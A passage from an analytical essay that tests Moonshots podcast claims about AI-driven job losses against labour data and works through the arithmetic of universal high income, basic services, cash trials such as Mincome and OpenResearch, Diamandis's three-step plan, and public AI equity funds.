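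Both studies can be right. A computer science graduate who works in a shop because she cannot get a programming job is missing from ADP's data on the exposed occupation, but the household survey counts her as employed. The household survey also has a much smaller sample, so it could miss a modest effect.

The underemployment rate should include graduates working in shops, since it counts people in jobs that do not normally need a degree. Yang put it at over 50 percent for recent graduates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's latest figure is 42.5 percent, with unemployment at 5.2 percent, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Recent graduates now have higher unemployment than the average worker, a reversal that Olson (2026) dated to early 2019 in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*. AI did not start that trend, but it may be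 adding to it, since the gap is now the widest on record.

### The argument that the effect lags

Musk's point about inertia lets the hosts explain the calm national figures by arguing that the job losses are still coming. Goldman's economists agree in part. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Briggs estimated AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, and found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. The share of Americans working as clerks, secretaries and machine operators fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. A company with healthy sales can put off layoffs, but in a slump it has to cut somewhere, and when orders return it finds it can manage without the people it let go.

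Goldman expects one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI has a larger effect. Its upper estimate of 9 percent is about 14 million workers, which matches the bottom of Yang's range, but Goldman spreads the losses over the whole transition to AI. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted Dong's view that AI's impact has become "increasingly visible in recent months". It also described an October memo in which Goldman saw the impact spreading from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

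If the losses do arrive with a recession, it will be hard at first to separate those caused by software from those caused by weak demand, because employers will be cutting jobs of every kind. It will be easier in the recovery, when employers usually refill the jobs they cut because of weak demand but not most of those they replaced with software. A forecast that allows for a lag of unspecified length can't be shown to be wrong, so the forecasts with dates are the useful ones. Blundin's has been wrong about 2026 so far, and Yang's will come true only if there is an extraordinary change in the labour market by next autumn.

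Losing a job can do lasting damage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that people displaced from AI-exposed work take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over do worst. AI also seems to make it harder for young people to get hired.

### Advice for people starting out

The show's usual advice is to start a company. In episode 220, Diamandis told Musk that the career of the future was finding a problem and solving it, not getting a job. The panel in episode 176 had reached much the same conclusion, and Ismail cited an Uber driver who had moved into managing rental cars and Airbnb homes. Gawdat replied that the panel's optimism reflected "problems of privilege".

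Yang agreed that entrepreneurship was the only career anyone could rely on, but thought it unsuitable for about 80 percent of people, including one of his two sons. He suggested the skilled trades as an alternative because he expects that robots won't replace plumbers for at least ten years. When Alexander Wissner-Gross asked why the trades could not absorb everyone who left office work, Yang said a country cannot employ ten times as many plumbers. Home care has plenty of vacancies, but it pays about $35,000 a year and workers soon quit.

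Diamandis took up the problem himself on October 31, 2026, in *AI Is Creating Two Different Futures for Young People* (Diamandis, 2026). He retold a *New York Times* story about a 22-year-old biology graduate who had applied for 511 jobs, including one at the grocery chain Whole Foods, which rejected her after a chatbot interview. He accepted that the economy and bad recruiting were also to blame, but wrote that companies were automating "the bottom rungs of the career ladder" before anyone knew how newcomers would climb it. This position is more cautious than the one in his 2016 essays, and it fits the payroll evidence fairly well.

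His hopeful example was Padmanabhan Krishnamurthy, a 27-year-old engineer at the network equipment maker Cisco. The company has given him unlimited use of AI and a team of two to rewrite 98 percent of its old code in 24 months. Diamandis notes that the result is still unproven. But Krishnamurthy came to Cisco when it bought a start-up he had co-founded, not through an entry-level job, so he had already done what Yang thinks most people cannot do. Diamandis says a project like this would once have needed huge numbers of engineers. If so small a team can finish it, Cisco will have less reason to hire the junior engineers who would have learned from the work, and it will eventually have to find its senior engineers somewhere else.

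## Proposals for living without wages, 2026

Musk's universal high income (UHI) is the most generous replacement for wages that the show has discussed. When Diamandis asked him in January 2026 how it would work, Musk talked mainly about prices (episode 220 transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). He reasoned that prices depend on the amount of money relative to output, so they will fall if AI and robots raise output faster than the money supply grows. Diamandis suggested calling UHI "universal high stuff and services", and Musk agreed that it did not rely on taxing and redistributing.

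In episode 239 of Moonshots in March, Musk called an economy ten times larger in ten years "a fairly comfortable prediction". If the money supply doubled over the same decade and money changed hands as often as it does now, there would be a fifth as much money for each unit of output, so the average price would fall by 80 percent.

The other part of UHI is government cheques. Musk said in episode 220 of Moonshots that government is too slow to keep up with AI, but that it can always issue people money, as it did during the pandemic. Printing money normally raises prices, but the government could print more without raising them if the economy grew fast. Tenfold growth in a decade is about 26 percent a year. Americans hold roughly $22 trillion in cash and bank deposits, so at that rate the government could add about $5.7 trillion in the first year, or $21,000 per adult, and keep prices level.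 With ordinary growth of 2.5 percent, it could add only about $2,000 per adult.

The cheque therefore depends on the growth forecast, and a larger cheque means prices fall less. If the government only doubles the money supply over the decade, instead of issuing enough to keep prices level, prices fall by 80 percent and the first year's cheque is about $5,900.

Musk admitted that he had not "got this all figured out" and said he was open to ideas. He predicted that UHI and social unrest would arrive together, because so much change would frighten people. By March he put the chance of a great future at about 80 percent.

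Diamandis asked who will have the money to buy what companies make if they stop paying wages. Lower prices wouldn't solve this, because someone with no income can't afford cheap things either. Musk replied by advising listeners not to save for retirement, saying savings would be irrelevant in 10 or 20 years. Fortune (2026) pointed out that nearly all financial professionals advise the opposite. People who take Musk's advice could be poor in old age if he is wrong, while those who save will have lost little if he is right.

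Musk also expects money to stop mattering. Fortune (2026) traced this idea to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines provide for everyone. But Musk told Diamandis that his wealth, which passed $1.1 trillion in June, consists of shares in his companies, not cash. Those shares could still matter without money, because whoever controls the companies would decide what the robots do.

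### What cheaper goods leave unpaid

If other prices fell by 80 percent but housing did not get cheaper, a household would still have a large bill. Housing might not get cheaper, since it requires land. American households spent an average of $81,905 in 2025, including 33.9 percent on housing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). If housing stays at $27,790 and the other $54,115 falls by 80 percent to $10,823, the same standard of living would cost $38,613 a year.

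| What happens to prices | Yearly cost of the 2025 standard of living | Share of 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $81,905 | 100% |
| Everything except housing falls 80% | $38,613 | 47% |
| Everything except shelter falls 80% | $30,482 | 37% |
| Everything falls 80% | $16,381 | 20% |

The third row is more favorable because the Bureau's housing category includes utilities, furniture and household supplies, which robots and solar power might well make cheaper, while shelter is mostly rent and the costs of owning a home. The Bureau also counts pension and insurance contributions as spending, but a household without wages would stop paying most of them. Leaving these contributions out of both totals raises the 47 percent to 51 percent.

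Cheaper goods could cut the income a household needs by half or more, but a household with no wages would still need $30,000 or $40,000 a year. In the second row, housing takes up 72 percent of the new budget, so a 20 percent rise in housing costs would add $5,558, more than half of what the household spends on everything else. Homeowners with fixed mortgages would owe the same amount however far other prices fell.

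### Cash, services or subsidised work

In episode 236 of Moonshots, in March 2026, the panel discussed where people's income should come from if not from wages. Wissner-Gross questioned whether universal basic income was the best policy. His first alternative was universal basic services, which people would get free, like Wikipedia, or in a bundle for perhaps $100 a month. He said AI could provide a city's medical care and special economic zones could fill with residential skyscrapers. He also suggested universal basic equity, in which everyone receives dividends from a public investment fund like those of Alaska and Norway.

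Yang liked all of these but wanted cash first because the government can put money into bank accounts almost immediately, whereas a skyscraper takes months or years to build even with permits. He added that local zoning rules make it hard even for the federal government to build more homes.

Wissner-Gross objected that cheques raise demand without adding supply. That matters most where building is slow, because landlords there can take part of every cheque by raising rents. But people who lose their jobs this year can't wait for homes that will be finished in 2030. Cash is the better emergency measure, though it will lose much of its value in expensive cities unless they also build more homes.

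Blundin agreed that speed mattered, but he thought people lose the motivation to work very quickly when someone pays them not to. He proposed that the government pay half or three-quarters of the wages for new jobs that use AI, and let companies choose the jobs. Ismail replied that Canada does a lot of this, but with so many rules that the money is hard to get. If the government paid half of the average hourly wage of $38, a worker would still cost the employer $19 an hour, while an hour of supervised robot work might cost about $16. With a three-quarters subsidy, the worker would cost $9.50, but employers would also claim the subsidy for people they were going to hire anyway.

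Yang thought the $1,000 monthly payment from his 2020 campaign was now too low and suggested about twice as much. Diamandis tried $50,000 a year for 200 million people, which would cost $10 trillion annually. That is about a third of American output in 2025 (roughly $31 trillion) and well above the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in total. Yang's figure would cost about $4.8 trillion a year for the same number of people.

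Yang doubted that Washington would act soon, and hoped that wealthy individuals would start with the regions where they live. He imagined gifts of $100 million or $500 million. A gift of $100 million would pay about 8,300 people $1,000 a month for one year. Gifts of this size could show that the idea works in one town, but not replace wages across a country.

### Two kinds of free services

Diamandis told Yang that a prize, the Abundance XPRIZE, would aim to supply food, housing, water, energy and bandwidth for $250 a month. In *From UBI to UHI (In 3 Steps)*, an essay in his Metatrends newsletter, he made $250 the eventual goal and set a first target of $1,000 a month for a family of four, including transport, to be reached between 2027 and 2029.

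The average household, which has fewer than four people, spent about $4,300 a month on food, housing and transport in 2025. The first target would therefore cut spending by more than three-quarters, and the second by 94 percent. The proposal was the top concept at XPRIZE's 2025 planning event, but Diamandis was still looking for a donor when he wrote the essay in spring 2026, and the competition does not appear to have opened since. A team might win by putting robot-built homes on cheap land, which would help people who can move there but do much less for someone whose family or remaining job is in San Francisco.

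In 2017, University College London's Institute for Global Prosperity proposed a version of UBS that did not depend on a fall in prices. Britain already provided free health care and schooling, and the institute wanted the government to add housing, food, local transport and internet access. The plan included 1.5 million rent-free social homes, free bus travel, and meals for households that could not afford enough food. The institute estimated the cost at £42 billion a year, or 2.3 percent of British output, and proposed to pay for it by taxing more of people's earnings.

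The London plan would give residents a right to services whatever they cost to provide, and the state would build homes without waiting for the market to make them cheap. A tax on earnings can fund these services while most people have jobs, but mass job losses would shrink the tax base just as more people needed them. Wissner-Gross's version avoids that problem if technology makes housing and medicine almost free to supply and suppliers pass on the savings.

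### What happened when people got cash

The largest recent American test of unconditional payments came from OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and their colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and employment by two percentage points. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects then faded.

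These results count against Blundin's fear that cash quickly destroys the motivation to work. They also give little support to Ismail's prediction that entrepreneurship "explodes" under a basic income, since recipients showed more interest in starting businesses but were not significantly more likely to do so. However, most recipients could add the money to wages, and they knew it would stop after three years, so the trial could not show how people live when payments are permanent and there is no job to go back to. The trial was also too small to affect rents, while payments to a whole country might.

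Ismail's other evidence was a Canadian experiment. He said that Manitoba introduced a UBI in the 1970s, that it was "staggeringly successful", and that officials cancelled it after two years because they realised people no longer needed government. The federal and provincial governments actually set up the experiment, called Mincome, to be temporary, with three years of payments to families. It was a guaranteed minimum income, not a UBI, so the payment shrank as a family earned more.

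Mincome closed in 1979 without a final report, after inflation and unemployment pushed up its cost, new governments with less interest in the project took office, and the money for analysis ran out. Officials put its records into storage in about 1,800 boxes. Nobody had yet worked out whether the project had succeeded, so success could hardly have been the reason for cancelling it. The best-known evidence of success came in 2011, when the economist Evelyn Forget found that hospital admissions in the town of Dauphin had fallen by 8.5 percent relative to a comparison group. Earlier studies had found only small reductions in work.

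### Diamandis's three steps

Diamandis's essay is the most detailed plan to come from anyone on the show. He calls it a thought experiment and divides it into three phases:

- 2025 to 2028: AI displaces workers faster than existing welfare can respond. The government pays $3,000 a month, and employers move to a 32-hour week at full pay so that more people keep a job.
- 2028 to 2031: companies that use AI and robots pay into a National Productivity Fund. The fund pays every adult an "Automation Dividend", which gradually replaces the government's cheques.
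- 2031 to 2035: automation makes housing, transport and other necessities much cheaper. The cheque stays the same but buys a comfortable life, and UBI becomes UHI.

Paying every adult would cost about $9 trillion a year, so Diamandis limits the first payments to the 50 to 80 million people who could not manage without them. That costs $1.8 trillion to $2.9 trillion, but the payment is no longer universal, and someone has to decide who qualifies. He expects to recover $400 billion to $600 billion by merging existing programmes and removing their administrative overhead. He puts the net cost at $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, but his own figures give about $1.2 trillion to $2.5 trillion. The overhead saving is doubtful, since Social Security, the largest programme he names, spends less than 1 percent of its budget on administration, and saving as much as he expects would require cutting people's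 benefits.

The Automation Dividend would be funded partly by companies that receive public land, radio spectrum, energy access or tax credits, which would agree to pay a dividend in return. Large companies that sell nationwide would also contribute for each full-time worker's worth of labour their machines displace. Diamandis presents this as profit-sharing because he thinks the industry would defeat anything called a robot tax.

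The contribution looks affordable for the average job. American pay and benefits average about $98,000 per employee, so a charge of $36,000 would leave a company with most of the saving, minus the cost of the machine. For a worker who costs $36,000 a year, the charge would cancel the saving, and the company would have no reason to automate. Counting the jobs replaced by AI would be harder. So far, AI seems to reduce hiring more than it causes layoffs, and a start-up that has always run on AI has never laid anyone off. Officials would have to estimate how many people each company would have employed without AI, and companies would dispute every estimate.

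The second and third phases also conflict, because the savings that would lower prices are the same savings that would add to the profit the fund shares. The more of them competition forces companies to pass on to customers, the less the fund can collect. Diamandis recognises a related danger, that a heavy charge would slow automation and delay the price cuts. He also concedes that lower production costs do not automatically reach consumers, and calls for strong competition policy, bulk buying by government and possibly subsidies. He still ends by calling UHI "arithmetically inevitable", which is odd for a plan that depends on so many conditions.

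The housing arithmetic does not work either. Metatrends projects that a $350,000 home will fall to $110,000 because labour is 40 to 50 percent of the cost of building and robots will cut labour costs by 50 to 70 percent. Those cuts would only bring the price down to between $228,000 and $280,000. The rest of the drop would have to come from cheaper land, for which Diamandis relies on his 2016 argument that distance will stop mattering.

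Diamandis calculates that, if everything goes to plan, a household with one $36,000 cheque in 2032 would live as well as one with $57,500 does today. That is less than the $68,983 that the middle fifth of American households by income spent on average in 2025. A couple with two cheques would do much better, but a single parent would have a basic standard of living rather than the life Musk describes. Diamandis also warns of a "valley" lasting until about 2031, in which many people would be living on the cheque while prices were still high.

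### From cheques to shares

By November, Diamandis had come to prefer giving people shares rather than money. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) still predicted that unrest would push the government into paying everybody $3,000 a month, but he now called this the renter's path, because people would receive money and own nothing that grows. He argued that "a paycheck gets spent and shares compound", a position close to the universal basic equity that Wissner-Gross had raised in March.

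Two announcements in October had encouraged him. Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved, although Yang had argued that companies could not justify to their shareholders a gift of this kind. Musk then promised one SpaceX share to every American child. Diamandis valued Anthropic's gift at $75 billion and Musk's at $10.5 billion. Americans earn about $43 billion a day in wages and benefits, so the two gifts together equal about two days' pay.

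Unlike a one-off payment, shares produce an income every year, but the amounts are still small. If the $85.5 billion went into a fund that paid out 4 percent a year, each adult would get about $13 a year. Diamandis expects AI to produce companies worth $100 trillion. If Anthropic became one of them, 5 percent of it would pay each adult about $740 a year, less than one month of the basic income Yang campaigned on. To pay every adult $36,000 a year, the fund would need about $243 trillion, more than the total wealth of all American households.

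Diamandis compared the gifts with the Homestead Act of 1862, under which the government gave settlers 160 acres each. A family could live off a farm of that size, but not off a SpaceX share, which was worth $146 in October. A public stake would have to be far larger to support a family. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half of the major AI companies for a fund he values at $7 trillion, and even that would initially pay little more than $1,000 per person a year. Ownership could eventually supplement a basic income, and it would give people a stake in the growth that the show predicts. It could replace wages by 2031 only if the companies grew enormously and the public owned a large part of them.

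### Khosla's objection

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early OpenAI investor, is nearly as optimistic about the technology as Musk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, reported Khosla's prediction that by 2040 an income of $10,000 could buy more than $100,000 does now, including housing. His doubts are about politics. When Musk said in July that money would not matter in 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

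Khosla expects that without government action, wealth will concentrate at the top and both physical and intellectual labour will lose their value. He called this outcome an "economic dystopia" in an essay quoted by Fortune (2025). He argues that capitalism exists by permission of democracy, and that if it leaves 80 percent of people behind, "they will revoke capitalism". That is a serious problem for Musk's version of UHI, which relies on prices to spread the gains and leaves ownership unchanged.

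Khosla proposes ending income tax from 2030 for people earning under $100,000 and taxing capital gains at the same rate as wages to replace the lost revenue. An income tax cut doesn't help people with no income, so the more relevant parts of his plan are a national wealth fund, taxes on AI and robots, and a basic income. All of these need legislation, which the owners of the world's most valuable companies would have good reason to oppose.

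Public opposition could also stop the abundance from arriving. Diamandis (2026), in *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*, wrote that 71 percent of Americans oppose a data centre in their community, and that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed data centres, had ordered audits of new requests. He thought people were angry about wages and the cost of living, and that the industry could win them back only with results they could see, such as a $400,000 house for $80,000. But the cheap house is supposed to come from AI run in those data centres, so the industry needs the public to be patient for years before it can offer much in return.
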